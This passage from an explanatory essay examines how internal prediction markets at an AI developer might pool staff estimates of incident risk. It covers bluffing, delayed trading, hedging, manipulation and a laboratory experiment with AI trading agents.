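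That gives the engineer little reason to hurry, whereas waiting would have cost $56 if the market had opened at 50%. Two tests for a rare event overlap very little because both will almost certainly pass. By the theorem, honesty is therefore the better strategy in the developer's market, but an engineer who is busy this week loses almost nothing by trading next month.

The hole and the model's behaviour are unconditionally independent, meaning that neither tells us anything about the other until we know whether an incident happened. Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium with such evidence if anyone trades more than once and every piece of evidence matters. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades, because whoever was about to reveal the last piece would rather bluff and trade again later. In *What You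 Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) found that people also delay when the number of trades is finite. If one person's last turn comes after another's, that person reveals nothing until the other has finished.

Both results extend to larger groups. Everyone who trades between an engineer's two turns counts as one person who holds all their evidence.

Economists call pieces of evidence substitutes if they overlap, and complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the puzzle, the engineer's half and the analyst's half would each earn $235 alone, averaged over what it might show. Together they are worth $560, which is $90 more than the sum, so they are complements. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives another proof that revealing everything immediately is an equilibrium when two traders'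 evidence is substitutes. According to *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018), later work by Chen and Waggoner shows that people with perfect complements wait as long as they can to tell the truth, while people whose evidence is neither substitutes nor complements may lie.

Two readings of the same quantity can also be complements. In one of Ban's examples, an expert gets a reading on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the public gets one on Monday. Each reading is too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone with a high reading and a low one can average them to find the exact answer. If the expert publishes on Sunday, the public has a 50% chance of working out the answer on Monday, but if the expert stays quiet, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce it on Tuesday.

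Shared mistakes discourage honesty less. Ban studies forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a company's earnings, with normally distributed errors. If two equally accurate forecasters start with no shared estimate, prompt honesty is best under the logarithmic rule unless the correlation between their errors is below −0.5. Colleagues who rely on the same dashboard will probably err in the same direction, so under this rule they have no reason to hide what they know. Under the quadratic rule, prompt honesty is never best in this setting.

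Staff at an AI developer will have both substitute and complementary evidence. Repeated tests of one model are mostly substitutes, since each adds less once the others are known. Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the monitoring and security around it are more like complements, worth more together than separately, because serious incidents often need several things to go wrong at once. The people with the most important evidence may therefore have the most reason to wait before trading on it.

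### Does the price get there in the end?

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) describes a more encouraging result, which the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012. If a contract is "separable", its price converges in every equilibrium to what it would be if all the traders had revealed their evidence. A contract is separable if, at any price other than the one the traders' combined evidence supports, at least one of them has private evidence that gives them a reason to trade.

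The hole-and-model contract is separable, so bluffing and waiting cannot keep its price wrong forever. For a contract that is not separable, suppose the risk is 2% if the monitoring software is the wrong version for the model and zero if it is the right one. One engineer knows which of two versions is installed, and another knows which one the model needs. If both versions are equally common, each engineer puts the risk at 1% whichever version they know about. Neither has any reason to trade at a price of 1%, so the price stays there, even though they could find out whether the risk is 2% or zero by talking to each other.

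Conitzer gives a similar example in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* and points out that it depends on exact equality. If the model needed one version 51% of the time, the engineer who knew about the monitor would move the price to 0.98% or 1.02%, and the colleague could work out the rest. But in the developer's market, the engineer's expected profit would be two cents, and the colleague would have to notice a change of 0.02 percentage points.

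A better remedy is to add a second contract that pays according to which version of the monitor is installed. One engineer trades on it, and the other sees its price before trading on the incident. But it is hard to know which contracts to add. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan show that a sponsor who does not know how evidence is spread among traders may need a very large number of contracts, even to learn about one event.

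*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) concludes from Ostrovsky's theorem that markets fail to pool evidence because of limits on what their contracts can express, rather than because traders are strategic. This holds only in the long run, because the theorem assumes that risk-neutral traders take turns trading forever. The developer's contract lasts 12 months, and the board may need an estimate in March.

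### Paying less for late trades

The developer could discourage waiting by shrinking payments over time. In the puzzle, it would have to cut the payment for the engineer's second turn by more than 37% before trading at once paid better than waiting. Chen and colleagues discount every gain and loss more heavily as trading goes on. They prove that when two people with unconditionally independent evidence take turns under this rule, the expected gap between the price and the right answer, measured by relative entropy, shrinks exponentially, although people may still bluff along the way.

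Ban proposes discounting each report's score according to when the report was made. Chen and colleagues instead apply the same discount to the new score a trader receives and the old score the trader pays. If the discount is steep enough, Ban's formula makes it best for traders to report honestly and promptly with many kinds of evidence. It would not work for the developer's puzzle, because the logarithmic rule puts no limit on what the engineer could win from an analyst who had pushed the price to 100%.

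Ban's formula also pays people for repeating the current price. If the discount reduced scores by 10% between two reports, an employee who believed the current price of 1% and reposted it would expect to make $56. Ban considers this ugly but minor, since the sponsor's expected loss remains bounded. Subtracting this payment would give Chen and colleagues' formula.

For a safety question, the larger problem is that people who learn something late are paid less. Suppose the developer used Chen and colleagues' version and cut payments by 5% a month. Evidence of a failed test would be worth $382 in January but only $217 in December, although a failure in December is just as alarming. Moving the price would also become cheaper. An engineer would risk $204 to raise it from 1% to 3% in January, but only $116 in December.

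Another remedy is to let each person trade only once. People then trade honestly but not necessarily promptly, because they look for the best moment to use their turn, and the market loses anything they learn afterwards. Conitzer suggests asking people to report their evidence instead of a probability, and paying them the average of what that evidence would have earned across every possible order of reports. The engineer who found the hole would expect $1,874 whether they reported first or last. Conitzer thinks a rule that processes evidence in this form is probably impractical, and sketches a version in which some people describe what they know in words and others turn each statement into a probability. The developer could have its engineers write the statements and a few good forecasters do the trading.

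### What traders did in experiments

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) tested some of these predictions in laboratory markets where people traded using market scoring rules. They varied whether the traders' pieces of evidence were substitutes or complements, and whether people traded in a fixed order. Prices were more accurate with a fixed order. In the fixed-order markets, people with complements delayed their trades more, as the theory predicts, but they did not bluff more. Reporting probabilities rather than buying shares made no significant difference. This suggests that the developer's staff are more likely to withhold what they know than to mislead others, and that giving them scheduled turns might help.

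Prices in experimental markets often miss private evidence for other reasons too. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* cites Page and Siemroth's analysis of 664 such markets, which found that prices incorporated almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

In the paper's experiment, three AI agents took turns for three, six or nine rounds. Each agent privately received the answers to one or two of three yes-or-no questions, and the three answers together determined the contract's payout. All the contracts were separable, so perfectly rational traders should have found the right price every time. The experiment covered 3,500 markets with eight models in January 2026 and another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. The table gives the share of markets that ended within ten percentage points of the right answer.

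| When the contract pays | The true answers | Four most capable teams, January | Four frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two answers are yes | All yes | 66% | 81% |
| All three are yes | One is no | 87% | 100% |
| All three are yes | All yes | 44% | 51% |
| Exactly two are yes | All yes | 22% | 17% |

The two middle rows resemble the developer's puzzle, in which an incident needs several conditions at once. The April agents always got the price right when one condition was missing, but only about half the time when all three were present, which would mean an incident in the developer's case.

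In the last row, each agent knew the other two answers but not its own. An agent that saw two yeses could not tell whether there were two or three in total. The third agent could have worked this out because the first two left the price at 50%, but doing so takes several steps of reasoning about what others know. Two-thirds of the April markets ended near 50%. The January teams were confidently wrong in 9% of these markets, and the April teams in 10%.

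The agents withheld evidence but did not seem to have a coherent plan for profiting from it later. Telling them to maximize their profit over the whole market, rather than the current round, had no detectable effect on accuracy. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and agents were more likely to reveal their evidence in public comments in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew the market would last nine. Agents whose own last turn came earlier were not more forthcoming on that turn, although revealing their evidence could no longer have reduced their profit.

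If the developer let its own AI systems trade alongside staff, the systems might add evidence from logs that nobody has time to read. The experiment gives little reason to rely on AI systems to infer what staff know from how they trade, though models released since April may do better. The developer would also have to limit the AI systems' stakes, or one with a high risk tolerance could outweigh many employees. Ten copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes.

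### Colleagues who trade as one

Staff who work in the same building can compare notes before they trade. In the puzzle, this helps the board, which would get the right number sooner. The engineer and the analyst could settle the question together, move the price straight to the correct value and share the profit. The developer would pay no more than if they had traded separately, but colleagues who had hoped to profit from the same evidence would earn less.

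Collusion does more harm when it removes a reason to trade early. Two engineers with separate failed tests have a small reason to hurry, since either could take some of the other's profit. If they agree to share their winnings, and nobody else has similar evidence, they would earn the same by trading on the last day as on the first. The board could then see an estimate of 1% for most of the year. Discounting the payoffs from late trades would give the engineers a reason to trade sooner. A group can also wait, like the engineer in the puzzle, for an outsider who holds missing information.

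Two staff members working together can also get round a limit of one trade per person. One makes a misleading trade, and the other corrects the price after an outsider has reacted to it. Their profit comes from the outsider, and the price is wrong until the correction.

Trading through one person can also weaken a group's influence. Suppose the 30 staff who believe the risk is 5% each have a risk tolerance of $200, and ten of them leave the trading to one member. If the ten share the gains and losses, they can take on as much risk together as they could separately, and the price still settles at 1.8%. If the one who trades bears all the risk, the price settles at 1.6%.

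A group that holds all the relevant evidence still has no reason to leave the final price wrong. In the puzzle, the engineer and the analyst can share an average of $560 by correcting the price before the market closes. If they leave it at 1%, they get nothing, so they would need a reward from outside the market to make that worthwhile.

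## What changes if staff lose money when an incident happens?

If an incident happened, the developer's employees would also lose money outside the market, because their shares in the company would lose value and some of them would lose their jobs. An employee who buys incident shares may therefore believe that the risk is higher than the price, or may just want a payout to offset those losses.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by Kadane and Winkler, explains why trades alone cannot show which it is. A person deciding on a bet considers both how likely each outcome is and how much a dollar would be worth to them if it happened. If the event itself changes what money is worth to someone, economists call that person's utility state-dependent. Losing wealth has a similar effect on risk-averse people, because an extra dollar is worth more to them when they are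 poorer.

Suppose an employee buys a few shares and stops when the price reaches 6.3%. The same trade could reflect different beliefs about the chance of an incident, depending on how much a dollar would be worth to them after one. If a dollar would be worth the same with or without an incident, they believe the chance is 6.3%. If it would be worth 1.28 times as much after an incident, they believe the chance is 5%. If it would be worth half as much, because the incident had left little to buy, they believe the chance is 12%.

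Risk-neutral people avoid this problem. An employee who values every dollar equally makes the same trades with $50,000 of company shares as with none, since no bet changes what happens to those shares. Kadane and Winkler found that three ways of eliciting a probability (lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes) all recover a risk-neutral person's true belief. All three can fail when someone is risk-averse and has a stake in the event.

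### How far insurance buying moves the price

Under constant risk aversion, a loss equal to a trader's risk tolerance, t, makes an extra dollar about 2.7 times as valuable. Someone who would lose D dollars in an incident therefore trades as if their log odds were higher by D/t. With ℓ for the log odds of their belief and L for those of the price, the number of incident shares they want is:

t(ℓ + D/t − L) = t(ℓ − L) + D

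At any given price, they want one more share for every dollar they stand to lose. If the price equals their belief, they buy exactly enough to replace the whole loss. Adding up everyone's demand, as in the pooling formula without stakes, shows that the log odds of the settled price rise by:

Σ Dᵢ / (b + Σ tᵢ)

Suppose each of the 30 staff believes the risk is 5%, would lose $50,000 in an incident, and has a risk tolerance of $200,000. Their losses total $1.5 million and their risk tolerances total $6 million. With b at $10,000, the log odds rise by 0.25, and the price settles at 6.3% instead of 5%.

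The market maker sells too few shares to give staff much protection. Each pays $18 on average for about 633 shares, which would replace just over 1% of the loss. Their attempts to insure themselves still raise the market's estimate by about a quarter. Raising b to $6 million would halve this bias, but the opening price would then have half the weight in the final estimate.

Losses at one employer all push in the same direction, so they do not cancel as they might among strangers. The bias can also be much larger than in this example if staff hold most of their savings in company shares. People with logarithmic utility, who become more cautious as they get poorer, value an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. If they believe 5%, and their bets are small compared with their wealth, they stop buying at these prices:

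| Share of wealth lost in an incident | Value of an extra dollar afterwards | Price at which they stop buying |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times as much | 6.6% |
| 50% | 2 times as much | 9.5% |
| 90% | 10 times as much | 34% |

Some evidence suggests that people trade off a bet against an outside stake. For *Eliciting Beliefs* (2010), Armantier and Treich ran an experiment with 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants chose among payments that implied probabilities for 30 dice events, whose true chances ranged from 3% to 90%. A quadratic scoring rule paid them up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Some would also receive a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, and this group reported significantly lower probabilities. The direction of the effect fitted the theory better than its size did. Under the same theory, a loss would raise reports, though the experiment did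 not test one.

Armantier and Treich also show that an outside bet can completely hide what a person believes. If an employee could buy the same incident contract on a public site for 2 cents, they could bet on their opinion there and use the internal market only to balance their risks. They would then report 2% for any belief within a certain range. An employer that lets staff bet elsewhere on the incident may therefore find that its own market only repeats the public price.

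### Why $200 and $200,000 can both be right

In the earlier examples of office betting, each employee had a risk tolerance of $200. Someone with that tolerance would pay $87 to avoid a coin toss to win or lose $200, which is cautious but plausible. The same person would pay $49,400 to insure against a 5% chance of losing $50,000, which is absurd. With a tolerance of $200,000, they would pay a more sensible $2,820 for the insurance, but only 10 cents to avoid the coin toss.

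No single constant describes both decisions. People probably treat an office bet as a separate pot of money and hate to lose from it, while they judge a threat to their savings against everything they own. The price depends on which way of thinking they bring to the market:

| How the 30 staff think about the bet | Settled price |
|---|---|
| As a separate pot, with a tolerance of $200 and no thought for their savings | 1.8% |
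| As part of their whole wealth, with nothing to lose in an incident | 5.0% |
| As part of their whole wealth, with $50,000 to lose | 6.3% |

One employee can move the market most of the way from the first row to the last. If 29 staff bet from a separate pot and one uses the market as insurance, that employee buys about 19,000 shares for roughly $500, and the price settles at 5.8%. This is closer than 1.8% to the 5% that everyone believes, but only because a bias towards the opening price and a bias from hedging partly cancel, which a board could not count on.

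The board could try to correct the price for hedging. The company knows how many of its shares each employee owns, though not what else they own or how they feel about risk. If the price is 6.3% and the board correctly assumes an average loss of $50,000, it recovers the staff's actual estimate of 5%. If it assumes $25,000, it gets 5.6%, and if it assumes $100,000, it gets 3.9%. These errors are tolerable compared with the gap between 1% and 5%, but a mistake about whether staff are hedging at all would matter more.

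Macey and Enriques (2026) call the information in prices the main social product of prediction markets, although they accept that people could in theory also use them to manage risk. In the developer's market, trading to manage risk makes prices less informative.

### Rewards that do not work as insurance

Points that can't be exchanged for money can't offset staff's financial losses after an incident, so staff have no reason to buy them as insurance. If the points can lead to a cash prize, staff have that reason again. They may also value praise for a good forecast more or less after a disaster than in a quiet year. Weaker incentives can also make reports noisier. When Armantier and Treich paid people a flat fee and asked them to imagine the scoring payments, the reports were less biased but noisier. When they multiplied the real payments by ten, the bias grew.

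Shrinking the cash payments would not remove the hedging, because an employee who would be poorer after an incident values even one extra dollar more if one happens. In the formula, as b approaches zero, the bias approaches Σ Dᵢ / Σ tᵢ, which is slightly larger than before.

Hanson mentions paying in lottery tickets, an older remedy for risk aversion. A trader's score then buys chances of winning a fixed prize, say $1,000. Doubling the chance of winning doubles its value to anyone who maximizes expected utility, however cautious they are with dollars. Because a chance of winning can't fall below zero, the developer would give each trader some tickets to stake. With tickets, a dislike of risking $200 would no longer make staff stop at 1.8%.

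Paying staff in lottery tickets doesn't correct for their loss of savings, however. If a $1,000 prize is worth 28% more to an employee after an incident, each ticket for that prize is also worth 28% more. An employee who believes the chance of an incident is 5% therefore still moves the price to 6.3%. Kadane and Winkler find that lotteries recover a risk-averse person's belief only when they have no other stake in the event.

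For this harder case, Hanson proposed a lottery insurance game that people play before they receive any relevant information. At equilibrium, players have adjusted their holdings so that they later value lottery tickets as if the players were risk-neutral, had nothing at stake, and all shared a known starting probability. A scoring rule that pays in tickets then reveals how far each person's evidence should move that probability. If the starting probability is 1%, an engineer who learns of the failed containment test reports 4.8%.

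The game reveals what people have learned, but not what they believed at the outset. An employee who already thought the developer's 1% was far too low, but had no private evidence, would report 1%. The board might consider that disagreement the most useful thing its staff could tell it. The developer would also have to hold the game before anyone had relevant information, but its containment engineers have had some for years.

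A cap on holdings is easier to run. With a limit of 500 shares each, the lone employee who wanted 19,000 could raise the price only to 1.9%. If all 30 staff wanted insurance, they would all reach the limit and the price would stop at 4.3%, so the board would know only that each of them would have paid more.

### Traders who can change the outcome

An employee who holds incident shares gains if the incident happens. One who has sold them gains if somebody prevents the incident or if nobody finds out about it. Some of the people with the best information about an AI system can cause an incident, prevent one or hide one. According to InGame, a trade news site, legal scholars want prediction markets to drop "corruption-prone event contracts", in which a trader can help to determine the outcome, such as a referee's bet on calling a foul. An engineer can leave a known flaw unfixed, although no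 single engineer controls a catastrophe as directly as a referee controls a foul call.

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company whose staff bet on an event such as finishing a project on time. Each trader can also work to make the event more or less likely. Traders work toward the outcome they have bet on, so some of the effort is wasted when they bet on opposite sides. In the paper's example of two equally cautious traders, their efforts cancel completely only when the price is 50%. Below that, the trader betting on the event works harder.

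Someone who thinks a rare event is more likely expects the same effort to change its probability more. Suppose a buyer puts the probability of an incident at 3%, a seller puts it at 0.3%, and either could change the odds by a tenth. The buyer expects to raise the probability by 0.29 percentage points, while the seller expects to lower it by only about 0.03. This is worrying in a market on a disaster, because the buyer profits if it happens. A subsidized market may have no sellers among the staff. If all 30 employees believe the probability is 5% and the market opens at 1%, they all hold incident shares and the sponsor takes the other side of every bet.

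The model leaves out the employees' other reasons to care. It assumes that nobody's wealth depends on the event apart from their bets, and that causing the event costs a trader as much as preventing it. An employee with $50,000 to lose needs more than 50,000 incident shares before an incident would leave them better off than a quiet year. The subsidy determines how easily one person could reach that point from an opening price of 1%:

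| b | Price after buying 50,000 shares | Cost of the shares | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Almost 100% | $45,395 | $4,605 |
| $10,000 | 60% | $9,059 | $46,052 |
| $100,000 | 1.6% | $647 | $460,517 |

A large subsidy makes sabotage cheaper and harder to see. With b at $10,000, anyone who bought enough shares to profit from a disaster would push the price to 60%, which the board would notice. They could not win enough from the sponsor to cover the $50,000 loss, though they might win more from colleagues who sold them shares as the price rose. With b at $100,000, the same position would cost $647 and hardly move the price.

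Carelessness is a more realistic worry than sabotage. The engineer who raised the price from 1% to 3% holds 11,190 incident shares. If they put off a repair and the risk rises by one percentage point, their expected winnings rise by $112, but their expected loss on company shares rises by $500. They would also face dismissal, and possibly prison if people died. A contractor with no company shares would be deterred only by dismissal and prison. The developer could cap each person's incident shares at the amount they would lose on company shares in an incident, but such contractors could then buy none.

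*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for two employees who work on a project and bet on its success. If the company rewards effort enough, both work hard and report honestly, as they would without a market. If effort leaves them sufficiently worse off, they slack, also as they would without a market. When they would otherwise be equally well off working hard or slacking, the market can give them a reason to slack or misreport. The proofs do not cover cases where one choice is only slightly better, so a weak reward for effort may not be enough. The model assumes two risk-neutral employees, a yes-or-no event and a quadratic rule, and extends only to four rounds of trading.

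### What it costs to reward only good conduct

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, identify all the proper scoring rules under which no forecaster ever gains by doing harm. They also show that, with n forecasters, the sponsor may have to pay roughly n times as much as under a rule without this property.

The extra cost arises because each trader in a shared market also pays the previous trader's score. When the developer paid one employee directly by the logarithmic rule, a report of 5% earned $1,487 in a year without an incident and lost $27,957 in a year with one, so that employee had a strong financial reason to prevent an incident. In the developer's shared market, the engineer who raises the price to 3% gains $10,986 if an incident happens and loses $204 if none does. To remove this incentive, the developer could promise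 every trader a fixed bonus of $11,190 for a year without an incident and cap each trader's incident shares at the same number. The bonus does not depend on the report, so a risk-neutral trader would still report honestly. For 30 staff, it would cost $335,700 in almost every year.

Company shares already work like such a bonus, since they are worth more if no incident happens. But a risk-averse employee will want to insure against losing the bonus by betting that an incident will happen. The $50,000 loss that keeps staff from wanting a disaster therefore also raises the price from 5.0% to 6.3%. Insuring staff in full would make the estimate more accurate, but it would also remove their financial reason to prevent the incident, so a board would do better to accept an overestimate of that size.

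### Agreeing on the outcome, or hiding it

Traders can change some outcomes without spending anything. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study two people, Alice and Bob, who trade on a result that they later decide by voting. Alice trades first. Bob may then trade, and if he doesn't, he votes honestly. The contract pays the average of the two votes, and the market opens at 50%.

The game has two kinds of equilibrium. If Bob is likely enough to stay out of the market, Alice has to forecast his honest vote, and her price is her true expectation of the result. This requires at least an 80% chance that Bob stays out, and sometimes more than 95%. If he is likely to trade, she moves the price to 80% or 20%, he moves it on to 100% or 0%, and both vote to match. Under the logarithmic rule, Alice then takes 68% of the profit. The final price matches the result exactly, but the sponsor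 learns almost nothing from it about what either of them knew.

Alice and Bob are risk-neutral, have no stake in the result and lose nothing by voting either way. These assumptions could fit two reviewers who decide whether a model passes a safety check, or whether a minor breach goes into the incident log, but they don't fit a disaster. According to Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, later work by Freeman and colleagues shows that if a sponsor limits how much each person can spend on forecasts, it can design payments that make people report the outcome honestly.

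Contracts on lesser incidents need such protection most, because an employee could easily cause one and would lose little if it happened. On a contract that opened at 40%, with b at $10,000, an employee could make up to $9,163 from the sponsor by betting on the incident and leaving a network permission open. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that sabotage should be less common in prediction markets than in stock markets, where far more money is at stake, unless the event is much easier to influence than a company's share price. It first recommends making sure that investigators can subpoena the trading records.

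Records would also help against concealment. The product manager who lowered the price from 5% to 2% is $9,474 better off if the year ends without a recognized incident. If the manager found signs of an incident in December, they could keep that money by saying nothing until the market closed. With $50,000 in company shares, the manager already had a larger reason to stay quiet, and so did most of their colleagues. The engineer has a reason to speak up, because their 11,190 market shares pay only if the outside judge learns of the incident.

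## What changes if the number can slow the company down?

An employee who is neutral about risk has no reason to use the market as insurance, but may still have a reason to trade dishonestly, because trades can move the pooled number and a decision the employee cares about may depend on it. If the board delays a release whenever the number is high, everyone whose bonus depends on that release will want a low number. So will anyone who fears that a high number would alarm regulators, or investors if the company is about to sell shares. Employees who think AI development should slow down will want a high number.

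Some companies have already tied decisions to market prices. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy let employees trade shares in new technology ideas, and funded research on the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) cites this case and works out how a stake in the decision changes the way people trade.

### A test result that only one person has seen

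In the paper's model, two risk-neutral people trade once each under the logarithmic rule. The first has favourable or unfavourable evidence. Only the first receives an outside payment, which depends on the price after the second has traded. The first trader wants a high price, but the results also apply to someone who wants a low one, because the rule treats the two outcomes alike.

Suppose the invented developer's board will delay a release if the market closes above 3%, and a delay would cost a test lead a $10,000 bonus. Only the test lead has seen the result of one test, which fails one time in ten. The risk of an incident is 1% if the test passed and 5% if it failed. A colleague with no evidence of their own trades after the test lead.

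If the colleague takes the price at face value, a test lead who has seen a failure can save the bonus by not trading. This misleads the colleague by leaving the price at 1%, where the market opened. It costs the test lead only the $413 they could have expected to make by raising the price to 5%.

Honest trading is stable only if lying would cost a trader at least as much as they would gain outside the market from being believed. The cost is b times the relative entropy between the honest report and the false one. The test lead would lose $413 in the market by lying and gain $10,000 outside it, so honest trading is not stable.

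A colleague who knows about the bonus will not take a price of 1% at face value. That is a problem for a test lead who really has seen a pass, because the colleague may suspect a failure and raise the price. The test lead can remove the suspicion by pushing the price so low that nobody who had seen a failure would find it worthwhile. With b at $10,000, the proof requires these trades:

| Gain from being believed | Price that proves a pass | Average cost to a test lead who has seen a pass | Loss to cover if an incident happens |
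|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 0.64% | $9 | $4,427 |
| $1,000 | 0.27% | $59 | $13,140 |
| $10,000 | About 4 in 100 billion | $1,837 | $193,651 |

The colleague then moves the price back to 1% and, on average, gains what the test lead lost. The proof works because setting a very low price costs less on average for someone who has seen a pass, since they think an incident is less likely. Chen and colleagues compare it to the economist Michael Spence's model of education, in which a degree can show that a worker is productive because productive workers find it easier to get one.

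The market can therefore reach the right price even though one trader wants to distort it and everyone knows this. Such an equilibrium always exists if the two traders' evidence is independent. Otherwise, it can fail to exist if a trader with unfavourable evidence has much more to gain from being believed than one with favourable evidence. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a trader who wants a high price would push it as high as 63% to hide unfavourable evidence, but barely above zero to prove favourable evidence.

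Even when a revealing equilibrium exists, other equilibria may lose information. The test lead could leave the price at 1% whatever the test showed. The colleague would learn nothing from that and move the price to 1.4%, the average of 5% one time in ten and 1% the rest of the time. The board would then release the model even after a failed test.

Chen and colleagues consider the cheapest revealing equilibrium more natural than many of the others, partly because it is the best revealing equilibrium for the person with the stake. That argument is reasonable for a $600 stake, but the test lead would have to risk $193,651 to protect a $10,000 bonus. A perfectly risk-neutral person would take that risk, but a real employee would probably leave the price alone.

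### When nobody knows who has a stake

The costly proof also depends on the colleague knowing about the bonus. Chen and colleagues consider a first trader who has a stake only with some fixed probability. The second trader knows this probability but not whether the stake exists. If the stake is large, no equilibrium reveals everything. A disinterested person who has seen a pass has no reason to pay for proof and posts 1%. An interested person who has seen a failure can then post 1% too, and nobody can tell the two people apart.

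Suppose half of the people who might have run the test would lose a bonus. A failed test would show up in the price only if the person who ran it had no bonus at stake, so the price would reflect only half of all failures. A colleague who saw a price of 1% and understood this would raise it only to 1.2%.

No study has tested which case fits the staff of an AI developer, but the one where traders are uncertain about each other's incentives seems closer. Traders know who the others work for, but they usually don't know how many shares a colleague owns, whether a bonus depends on a release date, or whether the colleague privately hopes that the industry will pause. They may not even know which way a colleague would like the price to move. Although the developer could not publish traders' convictions, it could bring the market closer to the case where costly proof works by publishing each trader's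 shares and bonus terms.

*Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies a more extreme manipulator, who has no evidence, wants the highest possible price and does not care about losing money. If the other trader knows who the manipulator is, they ignore the manipulator's trade, so it affects the final price only if it comes last. If the other trader suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the strongest possible evidence and the other trader believes it. If the other trader suspects manipulation but isn't sure, always making the strongest claim could give the manipulator away, so the manipulator may vary between several strong claims.

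Suspicion of manipulation can lead to worse decisions even when everyone is honest. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers could base decisions on a market. The managers underused prices when manipulators were present, and also chose worse policies when they only suspected manipulation. A board that knows its staff own shares might likewise ignore an accurate number.

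### How large a subsidy would deter a lie?

The developer could try to make lying unprofitable by raising b. A false price costs the liar b times the relative entropy, so the b required to offset a $10,000 gain is $10,000 divided by the relative entropy. The table also covers an employee who would gain the equivalent of $10,000 from a delay. The rows with a false price of 3% are for people who move the price only as far as the board's threshold.

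| True belief | False price | Average cost of the lie at b = $10,000 | b needed to deter a $10,000 gain | Most the sponsor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $413 | $242,000 | $1.1 million |
| 5% | 3% | $57 | $1.7 million | $8.0 million |
| 1% | 5% | $247 | $404,000 | $1.9 million |
| 1% | 3% | $92 | $1.1 million | $5.0 million |

Lying costs little when there is a hard threshold, because the liar has to move the price only far enough to cross it. The figures also assume risk-neutral traders. If the 30 staff believed the probability was 5% and each had a risk tolerance of $200, a market with b at $242,000 would settle at 1.04%. The subsidy that kept them honest would also keep their opinion from moving the price much.

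Betting against a rare incident ties up a lot of cash. Pushing the price from 5% down to 1% requires a deposit of $16,094. Instead of betting, an employee who wants a low number would therefore prefer to keep quiet, as the test lead did.

The last person to trade before the board looks can distort the price without fooling anyone, because nobody is left to correct it. GE Energy's five-day average would help, since a manipulator would have to hold the price down for days while colleagues could profit by raising it. The board could also read the price at a random moment.

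### Could manipulators make the price more accurate?

Hanson has argued for years that manipulators could make a market's price more accurate. His blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* responds to the worry that oil and coal companies would distort a market on climate change. A company that buys shares to raise the price does raise it, all else being equal. But other traders expect to profit from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the truth. Knowing that such people may be in the market gives them more reason to trade and to look for information, so the price should be more accurate on average. Hanson says this applies if almost anyone can take part.

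*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) sets out the argument formally. In the model, a manipulator wants to bring the price close to a target that the other traders don't know. The other traders allow for the average target, so it has no effect on prices. The more uncertain they are about the target, the more an informed trader can earn, which can make prices more accurate. Huang and Shoham object that the result requires the other traders to know the target's average and spread, concerns accuracy only on average, and does not cover market scoring rules.

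Part of the reasoning carries over to the developer's market. If a manipulator pushes the price from 5% to 1%, the next person who believes 5% expects to make $413 by pushing it back, and needs a deposit of only $412. The manipulator has to deposit $16,094 each time. Traders can therefore correct false reassurance cheaply, provided that somebody is willing to do it. A false alarm is harder to correct because the person correcting it needs the larger deposit and the manipulator needs the smaller one.

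Early experiments supported Hanson. In one he published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006, traders bought and sold an asset that could pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half of the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so together the traders knew the answer. In some markets, half of the traders also earned more if the median trading price was higher. They tried to raise prices, but the others allowed for this by accepting trades at lower prices, and accuracy did not suffer. Everyone knew that some traders had a bonus for higher prices, but not which traders had it.

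Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, designed a harsher test, and the result went against Porter's earlier one. Eight traders each received a hint about which of two events would happen, and each hint had a two-in-three chance of being right. Forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought it showed. In 16 of the 20 rounds with manipulation, one extra trader knew which event would happen, held a third of all the money, and was paid only according to how much the forecasters invested in the wrong event.

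Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and what all the hints together implied was 0.69. In a second market, where the ordinary traders had more cash, it was 0.59. With manipulators it was 0.02, which is no better than chance. Inexperienced forecasters made investments that were negatively correlated with the truth. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of rounds. Each kind of session was run only once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment shows that a rich and determined manipulator can make a price useless.

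The forecasters who did best paid more attention to the offers traders had posted than to trading prices, because the manipulators had less effect on the offers. The developer's board could not do the same, because staff who trade with an automated market maker don't post offers.

For *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi ran a field experiment on 817 markets on the play-money site Manifold. They randomly chose whether to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 points or leave it alone. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. One reason may be that people who see a new price assume that whoever moved it had information. A shorter study with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Manifold had about 10,000 active users at the time,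 compared with the developer's 30.

### When everyone leans the same way

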